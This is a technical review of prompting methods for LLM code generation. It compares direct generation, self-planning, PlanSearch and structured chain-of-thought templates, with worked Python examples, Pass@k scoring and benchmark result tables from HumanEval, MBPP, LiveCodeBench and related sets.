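# Structured planning and template-based prompting for code generation, compared with free-form reasoning

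## The methods being compared and how code is scored

Code generation means producing a working computer program from a description, usually in ordinary language, of what the program should do. Large language models, which are trained to predict how a text continues, now do much of this work. The simplest method is to give the model the description and use the program it returns. Researchers have also tried having the model first reason loosely in writing, write a short plan, or fill in a fixed template. Whether this extra writing is worthwhile depends on the model, the task and, more than one might expect, how the experimenters score the code.

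### How a model writes a program

A prompt is the text that a model receives. For a coding task, it typically contains a function's name and arguments, a sentence or two about what the function should return, and a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. It can also contain exemplars, which are worked examples placed before the real task to show the kind of answer the experimenter wants. A "3-shot" prompt has three exemplars and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. Adding exemplars does not change the model itself.

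Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. To write a program, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. At zero it always picks the most probable token, while at higher values it can pick less probable ones, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different programs.

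Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the process as a product of probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here X is the task description, Y the program, y_t its t-th token, and y_{<t} all the program's tokens before that one. Each token depends on everything to its left, which is why writing something before the code can matter at all. If the model first produces some reasoning C, every later token depends on C as well:

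$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(C \mid X) \cdot P(Y \mid X, C)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing that reasoning, and the second is the probability of writing the program given that reasoning. A sound plan makes a correct program more likely, but a wrong plan can make it less likely. The model may still write code that departs from the plan, because the plan only changes the probability of each program.

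### What comes before the code

The methods fall along a line, according to how much the prompt dictates about the text that precedes the program.

The methods differ in how much structure they impose on what the model writes before the code. In direct generation, the model writes code straight from the task description. Papers often call this "zero-shot", although other methods can also work without exemplars. In free-form reasoning, the model writes out reasoning before the code, with no prescribed form or order. The simplest version, zero-shot chain-of-thought, adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate at length before answering, do this without the phrase. Self-planning adds more structure by having the model write a short numbered list of steps, then write code from the task and the list together. Template-based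 methods impose the most structure, because the model has to fill in a template. In the best-known one, structured chain-of-thought (SCoT), the model first states the inputs and outputs, then writes steps built from the three basic structures of programming: sequence (do this, then that), branch (if this, do that) and loop (repeat).

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, distinguish plans from reasoning by content, not length. A reasoning process may include exploration, competing attempts and second thoughts, while a plan contains only the final solution. Their planning prompt forbids deliberation, discarded approaches and code. Plans are harder to separate from templates. Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, sort prompts into plan-based and structure-based, but the plans that Wang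 and colleagues collect fall somewhere between the two because their numbered steps also spell out data structures, edge cases and control flow.

It also matters which model writes the plan or reasoning. The planner is the model that writes the plan, and the coder is the model that turns it into a program. One model can do both, as the name "self-planning" suggests. The comparison by Jin and colleagues uses separate models. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the plans and fills in the templates for all six coders, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, supplies the long free-form reasoning.

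### A running example

One small task for these methods is to write a function that returns the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. The Fibonacci sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. The prompt gives the first five answers, which are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89.

In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) give an example of direct generation by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, on a task that asks for Fibonacci numbers that are also prime. The program hard-coded the five answers given in the prompt and, beyond those, computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. It therefore matches every example in the prompt but omits the primality requirement. The Fibonacci number after 89 is 144, which is even, so a correct program has to skip it and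 return 233.

This failure seems typical of problems that combine several requirements. Jiang and colleagues count 58 such problems in the same problem set, and direct generation solved 11 of them. They do not score the eight exemplars in their planning prompt, which include the Fibonacci task.

### Pass@1, Pass@k and two kinds of percentage

Researchers score generated code by running it against unit tests, which call the function with a known input and compare the result with the correct one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue against comparing the program's text with a reference solution instead, because a great many different programs do the same job. They found that programs that behave differently from the reference often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs that behave identically. Unit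 tests score only the code, so a clear plan gets no credit if the code written from it fails.

Pass@1 is the share of problems whose first generated program passes all the tests. It is all or nothing: a program that trips on one obscure input scores the same as one that does not run. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs per problem, with n no smaller than k (they use 200), count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over all problems:

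$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, the formula gives 3/10 for k = 1. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 contain no correct program, so the result is 24/45, or about 53%.

Scores depend heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred. But a user can only reach the Pass@100 rate by picking out the correct program, which in practice means already having the tests. With a further-trained version of Codex, the researchers got 77.5% by using the tests to choose a program and 44.5% by choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. The choice of k can also change which method scores higher. Jiang and colleagues prompted code-davinci-002 with examples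 of detailed step-by-step reasoning. This method scored higher than direct generation at Pass@1 (53.9% to 48.1%) but lower at Pass@10 (68.6% to 75.0%), apparently because the detailed steps made the ten programs too alike.

A gain can be reported in percentage points or relative to the starting score. On the same problems, Jiang and colleagues measured 48.1% for direct generation and 60.3% for self-planning, a rise of 12.2 percentage points. Their abstract gives the relative gain, 25.4%, which is that rise divided by the starting score of 48.1%. Excluding the eight exemplars, there were 156 problems to score, so the two results correspond to 75 and 94 solved problems, a difference of 19.

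The same gain in percentage points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is low. Going from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%, while going from 80% to 85% is a relative gain of about 6%, though both are rises of five points. A percent sign can refer to either kind of gain. Jin and colleagues write "+1.26%" for the difference between average scores of 58.86% and 57.60%, which is 1.26 percentage points.

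### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with tests. The two oldest in common use for scoring generated code are HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 Python functions to write, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because their model had already been trained on solutions to many public ones from the code-sharing site GitHub. MBPP, from Austin and colleagues, has 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks, usually as a single sentence with three tests, and Austin and colleagues later checked and edited 426 of them by hand.

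HumanEval and MBPP have both become less useful as benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval to 80 times as many tests, which lowered almost every score because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a leakage detector on the MBPP test problems and flagged 65.4% as contaminated, meaning that a model could have seen them in training. HumanEval also leaves planning methods little room for improvement, since GPT-5 solves 95.7% of it by direct generation in the experiments of Jin and colleagues.

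Dai and colleagues built MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) as a harder replacement. It has 210 new function-writing problems, 30 for each of seven kinds of difficulty, such as distracting detail, redefined concepts and awkward edge cases. The problem descriptions average 168 words. GPT-4o solved 91.0% of HumanEval problems but 51.1% of MHPP problems.

Two other collections use dates to limit contamination. LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), gathers programming contest problems and records when each appeared, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. It had 511 problems by May 2024 and has grown since. Wang and colleagues use the 175 from January to April 2025. Code2Bench, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), extracts functions from recent GitHub code and compares the model's version with the original on about 500 generated inputs. Its 2025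 release has 217 Python tasks that need nothing outside the language, 194 Python tasks that use common libraries (ready-made code), and 249 Java tasks.

BigCodeBench is the benchmark that focuses most on libraries. Jin and colleagues describe it as about 1,140 Python tasks that require a variety of external functions, with reference solutions averaging 33.5 lines. But their reported scores on it are all whole multiples of 1/148, which suggests that they ran 148 tasks rather than the full set.

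SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Software developers screened the reports and requests for fairness. The model receives one of them along with the project's whole codebase and has to edit the files. The edit counts only if the tests for the fix now pass and the tests for everything else still pass.

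### Standardised and open-ended tasks

Jin and colleagues treat HumanEval and MBPP as standardised and BigCodeBench as open-ended, and draw conclusions about which method suits each type. A standardised task is a short, self-contained function with a full specification and fixed tests. An open-ended task allows many acceptable designs and relies on outside libraries or existing code.

Coding tasks can be open-ended to different degrees and in several ways. One is how much they depend on other code. Zhang and colleagues separate functions that need only the language from functions that need well-known libraries, and they exclude functions tied to the rest of a project, which is the kind of code SWE-bench Verified uses. Another is how many answers are correct. Jain and colleagues drop contest problems that accept several answers, since a simple comparison of outputs cannot grade them. A third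 is how completely the task is specified. Even MBPP has gaps here, as one of its original tasks asks for the number of squares in a rectangle without explaining what that means. More open-ended tasks are not always harder. The ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested did better on the library tasks than on the self-contained ones, which demand more original logic.

The more open-ended a task is, the less reliably a fixed set of tests can recognise a good answer. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Every leading model covered by the audit could also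 reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

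## Asking the model for a plan first

In direct generation, the first lines of code commit the model to an approach. Self-planning (Jiang et al., journal version 2024) has the model list what the program must do before it writes any code. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls it the first method to make planning a systematic phase of code generation.

### Two phases and four rules

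Self-planning calls the model twice for each task. In the first call, the planning phase, the prompt contains several exemplars followed by the new task, and the model writes a plan for that task. Each exemplar is a task description and a short plan that a person wrote, with no code. In the second call, the implementation phase, the model receives the task description followed by the new plan, without the exemplars, and writes the program.

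Let X again be the task and Y the program, and let E be the exemplars and Z a plan. A model could write many different plans for one task, so the probability of a program is a sum over all of them:

$$P(Y \mid X, E) = \sum_{Z} P(Y \mid Z, X, E) \cdot P(Z \mid X, E)$$

Each term multiplies the chance of writing a particular plan by the chance of writing the program from it. Nobody can add up every possible plan, so Jiang and colleagues keep a single one:

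$$P(Y \mid X, E) \approx P(Y \mid Z, X) \cdot P(Z \mid X, E)$$

The right-hand side drops E from the coding term, on the assumption that the exemplars affect the code only through the plan. It also replaces the sum with a single term, for the plan the model writes by picking the most probable token at every step. (The paper calls the two sides proportional, but one term is a lower bound on the sum.) If the single plan is wrong, the method can't use a better one that the model might have written.

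The paper gives four rules for writing the exemplar plans. A plan is a numbered list. Each item is one easily implemented sub-task, phrased as a command that starts with a verb. The wording is short and high-level, so "Check if a number is prime" is a good step, but specifying which divisors to try is too detailed. The steps run in order but may use "if" and "loop", which structured chain-of-thought uses much more.

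These rules govern a plan's form but do not guarantee that it is correct. One of the paper's exemplars, for computing the lateral surface area of a cone, calculates the slant height and returns it without using it to find the area.

For the running task, which asks for the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number, a plan that follows the rules could be:

1. Write a helper function that checks whether a number is prime.
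2. Loop through the Fibonacci numbers in order.
3. If a number is prime, add one to a counter.
4. If the counter equals n, return that number.

A program written from it might look like this:

```python
def prime_fib(n):
    def is_prime(m):
        return m > 1 and all(m % d for d in range(2, int(m ** 0.5) + 1))

    count, a, b = 0, 1, 1
    while True:
        if is_prime(a):
            count += 1
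            if count == n:
                return a
        a, b = b, a + b
```

Steps 1 and 3 contain the primality check that code-davinci-002 left out in direct generation. For n = 6, the program counts 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89, skips 144 and returns 233. The plan does not specify how to test for primality or how to start the sequence, so the model has to work out both when it writes the code.

### The original experiment

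Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiment on code-davinci-002. They randomly chose eight exemplars for HumanEval from the benchmark itself and took eight for MBPP from its separate training problems.

They compared self-planning with direct generation, with exemplars that show only tasks and finished code, and with a version of chain-of-thought made for programming. To build the chain-of-thought exemplars, they had a model write detailed comments on the correct code for the same eight problems, then edited the comments by hand into numbered lists. These lists describe the code almost line by line. For a task that shifts each letter of a string four places along the alphabet, the plan has three steps and the detailed reasoning has nine, including one that creates an empty string. They also tried plans derived from correct code, discussed below. The table gives Pass@1 in percent. The "extra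 tests" columns use versions of the benchmarks with over a hundred more tests per task.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval, extra tests | MBPP | MBPP, extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 48.1 | 37.2 | 49.8 | 37.7 |
| Exemplars with code only | 52.6 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| Detailed reasoning | 53.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
| Self-planning | 60.3 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 41.9 |
| Plans derived from correct code | 74.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |

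Self-planning scored highest on all four sets among the methods that did not start from the correct answer. But its 12.2-point gain over direct generation on HumanEval overstates what the plan contributed, because direct generation had no exemplars, and showing eight solved problems without a plan gained 4.5 points. The advantage shrank further with the extra tests on HumanEval, where self-planning solved 72 problems, detailed reasoning 71 and exemplars with code 69. Many of the additional programs that passed the original tests with self-planning therefore seem to have failed on less common inputs, which a short, high-level plan is likely to leave out.

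Jiang and colleagues argue that plans help because they break a task into parts, whereas detailed reasoning is as hard to get right as the code itself. Some of their evidence supports this. Across HumanEval, direct generation wrote 1 helper function, detailed reasoning wrote 9 and self-planning wrote 37. On the 58 problems that combine several requirements, direct generation solved 11, detailed reasoning 18 and self-planning 40. One of these problems defines a "special factorial". Direct generation returned the ordinary factorial, while self-planning wrote the ordinary factorial as a helper function and used it to compute the special one.

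Self-planning solved 29 more of the 58 combined problems than direct generation did, but only 19 more across the whole set. If both counts come from the same runs, self-planning solved about ten fewer of the remaining problems than direct generation. The paper does not discuss this.

Self-planning also helped more on harder problems. GPT-4 rated the difficulty of each HumanEval problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers checked the ratings and sorted the problems into three groups. Self-planning raised Pass@1 from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest group, from 36.2% to 55.3% on the middle group and from 31.1% to 50.2% on the hardest. The middle and hardest groups both gained 19.1 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the easiest. The paper reports relative gains of 9.3%, 52.7% and 61.5%, which are largest for the hardest group because its starting score was lowest. The hardest group's scores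 do not correspond to whole numbers of its 43 problems, so they may not be exact.

The researchers reused the same exemplars, written with Python in mind, for three other languages. Pass@1 rose from 50.6% to 61.5% in Java, from 42.9% to 53.0% in Go and from 53.2% to 55.8% in JavaScript. They suggest that the plans suit languages that resemble Python, but JavaScript seems at least as similar to Python as Java and Go are. Even with plans derived from correct code, pass@1 in JavaScript reached only 60.3%, so the main difficulty there seems to have been turning the plan into code.

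The method also needed a capable model to write the plans. With four exemplars instead of eight, code-davinci-002 reached 59.0%. A smaller OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, scored 34.0% by direct generation, 30.1% with its own plans and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. The stronger text-davinci-003 rose from 55.1% by direct generation to 65.4% with its own plans, and scored the same with code-davinci-002's plans. Jiang and colleagues conclude that only large models can write useful plans, but most models can use a plan they are given.

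Ten programmers then rated code for 50 of the HumanEval tasks, without knowing which method had produced it. They found the self-planned programs the most readable, ahead of the benchmark's own solutions, probably because the plan stays in the program as an outline. They also rated these programs more robust than those from detailed reasoning. That seems inconsistent with the extra tests, where the two methods differed by only one problem.

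### Plans derived from correct code

The last row of the table estimates how much better plans could improve the results. To produce it, the researchers had a model convert each problem's reference solution into a plan, then asked code-davinci-002 to write a program from the task and that plan. They checked the HumanEval plans by hand and found badly described steps in about 3% of them.

With these derived plans, the model solved 116 of the 156 problems (74.4%), compared with 94 (60.3%) with its own. Better plans seem to account for the 22 extra solutions, but the model still failed 40 problems when it had a correct plan. The factorisation suggests that roughly 81% of the model's own plans were sound (60.3 divided by 74.4), assuming that faulty plans never led to correct programs and that its sound plans worked as well as the derived ones.

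The paper treats 74.4% as a low estimate of the ceiling, since someone could write better plans than these. But a plan derived from the answer can contain information that the task description lacks. The paper notes that MBPP descriptions are sometimes too vague for a person to work from. In those cases, a derived plan also reveals what the tests expect.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, ran a similar comparison with newer models and much harder problems. They gave 19 models 83 programming contest problems with no explanation of the solution, with an explanation the model had written itself, or with one written by the problem's setter or tester. The average Pass@1 was 23.2% with no explanation, 23.1% with the model's own, and 37.7% with the expert's. GPT-5 went from 67.5% with no explanation to 83.1% with the expert's. On the hardest third of the problems,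 the average with an expert's explanation was only 16.5%, so for most models writing the code remained a large obstacle even after someone else had worked out the algorithm.

Even an expert's plan is not a strict ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 solved 45.8% of these problems with its own explanations and 43.4% with the experts'.

### Choices in designing the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also tested about a dozen variants on HumanEval with code-davinci-002. The table shows each variant's score and the average number of tokens the model read and wrote per problem.

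| Variant | Pass@1 (%) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 48.1 | 131 | 42 |
| Self-planning, two phases, 8 exemplars | 60.3 | 1,885 | 111 |
| … with 4 exemplars | 59.0 | 1,048 | 114 |
| … with 2 exemplars | 54.8 | 700 | 111 |
| … with 1 exemplar | 53.2 | 518 | 107 |
| Plan and code in one phase | 62.8 | 2,355 | 106 |
| Plan as prose | 55.8 | 1,779 | 116 |
| Very short plan | 61.5 | 1,670 | 85 |
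| Detailed reasoning | 53.9 | 2,338 | 124 |
| Detailed reasoning as prose | 50.6 | 2,631 | 118 |
| Plan, then detailed reasoning, then code | 56.4 | 4,548 | 185 |
| Code written one plan step at a time | 28.2 | 2,219 | 154 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought, one phase | 18.0 | 277 | 79 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought, two phases | 50.6 | 506 | 382 |

The model can write the plan and the program in a single output (one phase) or in separate calls (two phases). One phase solved four more problems, but its exemplars must include code as well as plans. These exemplars take longer to write, and the code in them may account for part of the gain. Two-phase exemplars need only plans, and separate calls allow one model to plan and another to code.

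Most of the benefit comes from the first few exemplars. Planning with one exemplar gains 5.1 points over direct generation, and planning with four gains 10.9. Doubling from four to eight adds only 1.3 points (two problems) but uses 837 more input tokens. The number of exemplars barely affects output length. Jiang and colleagues recommend four or eight.

Removing the numbering and running the steps together as prose lowered the plan's score by 4.5 points, or seven problems. The same change lowered the score for detailed reasoning by 3.3 points. Because the two results agree, the numbered list is one of the better supported of the four rules.

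One variant cut each plan down to a few keywords. For the letter-shifting task, the exemplar plan reads "1. Alphabet, bias 4. 2. Latter bias, append." Keyword plans scored slightly above full-sentence plans and used the fewest output tokens of any planning variant. The researchers still preferred full sentences because people do not normally write plans in keywords. That is a reason to use full sentences when a person will read the plan, but it has no bearing on accuracy.

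Adding detailed reasoning between the plan and the code more than doubled the total tokens and lowered the score from 60.3% to 56.4%. The paper suggests this is because one layer of abstraction is enough for a short function, and every further layer adds another chance for a mistake.

When the model wrote a separate code fragment for each plan step and the fragments were combined into a program, it solved 44 problems, far fewer than direct generation. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of stopping at the right place. A plan step often corresponds to a few lines in the middle of a function, with no natural end, and models of this kind tend to keep writing.

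### The same phrase at 18.0% and 50.6%

The last two rows use the same instruction, "Let's think step by step", with no examples. The model solved 28 problems when it wrote the reasoning and the code together in one phase, and 79 when it used two phases, writing the reasoning in one call and the code in another.

Jiang and colleagues give no reason for the gap, but the token counts suggest one. The model wrote an average of 79 tokens in one phase and 382 in two. A direct answer took 42 tokens for the code alone, which leaves very few of the 79 for reasoning. It seems likely that many of the one-phase outputs stopped early, or mixed prose and code in a way that left no complete function to test. Two phases avoid this because the second call asks only for a program. One-phase self-planning also avoided it, presumably because its exemplars show the model where the code belongs.

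The 18.0% probably measures how often the output contained a usable program at least as much as how well the model reasoned. A reader who saw only one of the scores would conclude either that free-form reasoning ruins code generation (18.0%) or that it helps a little (50.6%). Comparisons between prompts need to use the same number of calls and the same method of extracting the code.

A fair comparison also needs to match the number of exemplars. The paper's best-known comparison puts self-planning with eight exemplars against direct generation with none, and self-planning leads by 12 points. A closer match is self-planning with one exemplar against two-phase zero-shot chain-of-thought. They scored 53.2% and 50.6%, a difference of four problems. Self-planning also used fewer tokens (625 in total against 887), so it still has an advantage, but its lead in score is much smaller.

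### Searching over several plans

Self-planning helped much less when the model made several attempts at each problem, which a user who can test programs may want. With ten programs per problem, it solved 76.3%, against 75.0% for direct generation and 68.6% for detailed reasoning. Its advantage over direct generation shrank from 19 problems at Pass@1 to two at Pass@10. It avoided the loss of variety seen with detailed reasoning because plans leave more of the implementation open.

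One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues sampled all ten programs for a problem from the same plan, so a bad plan could spoil every one of them. In the factorisation, this corresponds to sampling from only one term of the sum.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) introduced PlanSearch in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*. They observed that repeated sampling often produces small variations on the same wrong program, and they suspect this is partly due to training that rewards a chatbot for giving one correct answer. They ran two experiments to check that ideas were the right thing to vary.

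In one experiment, a model wrote a plain-language summary of each program that had passed the tests, and GPT-4o-mini then received the summary along with the problem. Scores rose significantly even when the summary was only 10 tokens long. This is the same method as deriving plans from correct code, except that the length of the plan varied.

The other experiment used 75 LiveCodeBench problems that GPT-4o-mini solved some of the time. For each problem, the model wrote five solution ideas and then 25 programs from each idea. Among programs written from the same idea, the success rate moved towards 0% or 100%. Whether the model solved a problem therefore depended mostly on which idea it happened to write.

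PlanSearch itself works as follows:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, some of which may be wrong.
2. The method forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations from the ones it contains, and the method combines these in the same way.
4. From each final combination, the model writes a solution in ordinary language.
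5. The model then gets the instruction to suppose that this solution is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
6. The model turns each solution into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

If every stage gave four observations, this would produce 121 combinations and 242 programs. In practice, PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem.

The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024 that were solved. In IdeaSearch, a simpler method from the same paper, the model writes a new solution idea for each program, and a separate call turns the idea into code.

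| Model | One direct program | 200 direct programs | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

The paper's abstract compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 77.0% with PlanSearch to scores of 41.4% and 60.6%, but those two scores belong to DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o. Claude's own scores are 40.3% and 55.6%. IdeaSearch accounted for more than half of the gain over writing 200 programs directly for each of the four models that do not reason at length by default, including 14.6 of Claude's 21.4 percentage points. IdeaSearch is close to self-planning with a new plan for every program, so writing several plans seems to matter more than the elaborate way PlanSearch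 builds them. For o1-mini, a reasoning model, PlanSearch added half a percentage point.

These gains appear only with several attempts. PlanSearch often lowered Pass@1, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, because spreading attempts over more ideas makes any one idea less likely to come up. On LiveCodeBench it did not clearly outperform repeated sampling until about four attempts. PlanSearch used 1,428 tokens per program, against 244 for direct generation. Wang, Cassano and colleagues estimate that it becomes the better choice above roughly 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for about 7 PlanSearch programs or 41 direct ones.

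Contest problems come with a few public example tests. When PlanSearch discarded every program that failed them, it reached 77.1% within 20 submissions, about what it had needed 200 to reach without the filter. The method would be much less useful to someone with no tests.

To test whether variety explains the results, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of programs for the same problem and judge whether they used similar ideas. Their diversity score is the share of pairs that differ:

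$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{number of similar pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Combinations of model and method with a higher D gained more between Pass@1 and Pass@200. The correlation is strong, but the gain is relative to each method's own Pass@1. A method that lowers Pass@1, as PlanSearch often does, therefore shows a larger gain even if its Pass@200 is unchanged.

Newer models' solutions still lack variety. *DivAlgo* (2026) compares equal numbers of model-written and human-written solutions to the same programming problems, using a score that roughly counts the effectively different solutions in a set. For sets of about 25 solutions, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 4.2, while the human solutions scored 13.3.

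Later methods have mostly kept the search and added feedback from running the code. S\* (2025) generates several programs in parallel, debugs each one repeatedly, and then chooses between them by writing new test inputs on which their outputs differ. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it solved 86.7% of LiveCodeBench. CodeTree combines choosing a strategy, writing code and repairing it in one branching search. Pujar and colleagues compared published scores for the same models and found that S\* did better than PlanSearch on LiveCodeBench, and CodeTree did better on the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with added tests. The scores come from separate papers with different prompts and test set-ups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

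*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes methods that explore ideas before coding, such as PlanSearch, from methods that explore the process of writing and debugging and methods that search programs directly. *ReMCTS* (2026) is in the last group. Each point in its search is a program with the results of trying to run it, and a diagnosis from one branch can guide later work on another. Running a program gives these methods evidence about it that PlanSearch does not have about a plan.

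### An obsolete model and 156 problems

The original experiment is good evidence that self-planning helped code-davinci-002 on short Python functions, but weak evidence about the models developers use now. Code-davinci-002 failed more than half of HumanEval with direct generation, whereas GPT-5 solved 95.7% of it in experiments by Jin and colleagues, so GPT-5 could not gain 12 points. In 2026, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that a model's own plan raised Pass@1 for some models and lowered it for others.

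With only 156 problems, small differences between methods are hard to measure reliably. Each problem accounts for 0.64 percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would score below 46% or above 54% about one time in three by chance. Comparing methods on the same problems reduces that noise, and the 19-problem gain over direct generation is probably real. The evidence for choosing between one phase and two, or between keywords and full sentences, is weaker because those differences are only two to four problems.

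The eight HumanEval exemplars add further uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues drew them at random once and did not repeat the main comparison with a different eight, so their figures don't show how much of the gain comes from planning and how much from that particular prompt. They name the choice of exemplars and the wording of the plans as the main threat to their results.

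## Giving the model a fixed reasoning template

In self-planning, the model sees a few example plans and decides how to word and connect the steps. A template makes part of that decision in advance. The best-known template is structured chain-of-thought (SCoT), from *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* by Li, Li and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025). They reasoned that programs consist of nested structures, so the reasoning that leads to a program should have the same structures. Ordinary chain-of-thought, first developed for natural-language tasks, produces a flat list of sentences.

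### What goes into the template

A filled-in SCoT starts with the input and the output, each with a name and usually a type. Numbered steps follow, which the model may connect only by sequence, branch and loop. A branch can have separate steps for each result of its condition ("if", "else"), and a loop can run for each item in a collection or while a condition holds. The structures can be nested. Li and colleagues chose these three because Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1966 that they are enough to express any program.

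Ordinary language fills in the rest. For the running task, the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number, the template could look like this:

```
Input: n: int
Output: result: int
1: Initialize count to 0, a to 1 and b to 1
2: while count is less than n do
3:     if a is prime then
4:         add 1 to count
5:         set result to a
6:     replace a with b, and b with the old a plus b
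7: return result
```

The template sets the starting values, which the self-planning version of this task left to the coding phase. Neither specifies how to test whether a number is prime, because "a is prime" is an acceptable condition in a SCoT.

The indentation matters most when one loop sits inside another. Li and colleagues use the task of finding the largest sum of any inner list in a list of lists, then dividing it by K. A plain chain-of-thought might run:

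1. Set the result to a very low number.
2. Go through the inner lists.
3. Set a running sum to 0.
4. Go through the numbers in the list.
5. Add the number to the sum.
6. If the sum is larger than the result, replace the result with it.
7. Divide the result by K and return it.

It is unclear from this list where either loop ends. Suppose the input is [[1, 2], [5, −3]] and K is 1. The inner lists add up to 3 and 2, so the answer should be 3. If step 6 belongs inside the inner loop, the program also compares the partial sums 1 and 5, and returns 5. If step 6 comes after both loops, the program looks only at the last sum and returns 2. The template rules out both wrong readings:

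```
Input: array: list of lists, K: number
Output: result: number
1: Initialize result to a very low number
2: for each list in array do
3:     Initialize sum to 0
4:     for each number in list do
5:         add number to sum
6:     set result to the larger of result and sum
7: return result divided by K
```

Careful prose could also specify the timing, for example with "after finishing each inner list" in step 6, but the template requires the model to do so every time.

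### Two prompts and a soft template

SCoT prompting calls the model twice. The first prompt contains three exemplars, each a task with a template that a person filled in, followed by the new task. Its instruction is to write "a rough solving process" that starts with the input and output and uses the three structures. The second prompt repeats the exemplars with finished code added, followed by the new task and the template the model has just written. Li and colleagues worried that a mistake in the first call would carry over into the second, so they warn the model that the solving process "may contain errors" and tell it to check the process before coding from it. A person can also read and correct the template between the two calls.

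This makes SCoT a soft template, because the model has to fill in the form but may correct or depart from its content when writing the code. A strict template requires the code to follow the form's content or the output to match an exact format, and requiring an exact format can itself lower accuracy.

One exemplar in the paper shows how loosely the template constrains the code. The task is to find the first repeated character in a string. The template returns the first character that appears more than once, but the code returns the first character it has already seen. For "abba", the template gives "a" and the code gives "b". The model therefore learns from an example whose code does not quite implement its template, although the mismatch may be accidental.

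Li and colleagues did not run a version without the instruction to check for errors, so their results don't show whether it helps.

### Results on two older models

The original experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and Codex (code-davinci-002, also used in the main self-planning experiment). Both models are out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The benchmarks were HumanEval, 500 MBPP tasks and MBCPP, a set of 435 similar tasks in C++. Every method except direct generation used three exemplars based on the same tasks. The exemplars for HumanEval came from MBPP, so none were drawn from the benchmark under test. The table gives Pass@1 in percent.

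| Method | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | GPT-3.5, C++ | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | Codex, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 49.73 | 37.07 | 47.53 | 40.20 | 27.07 | 40.25 |
| Exemplars with code only | 52.47 | 40.00 | 52.58 | 42.93 | 33.17 | 44.12 |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.29 | 41.83 | 53.51 | 43.79 | 35.66 | 45.79 |
| SCoT | 60.64 | 46.98 | 57.06 | 49.82 | 38.29 | 48.34 |

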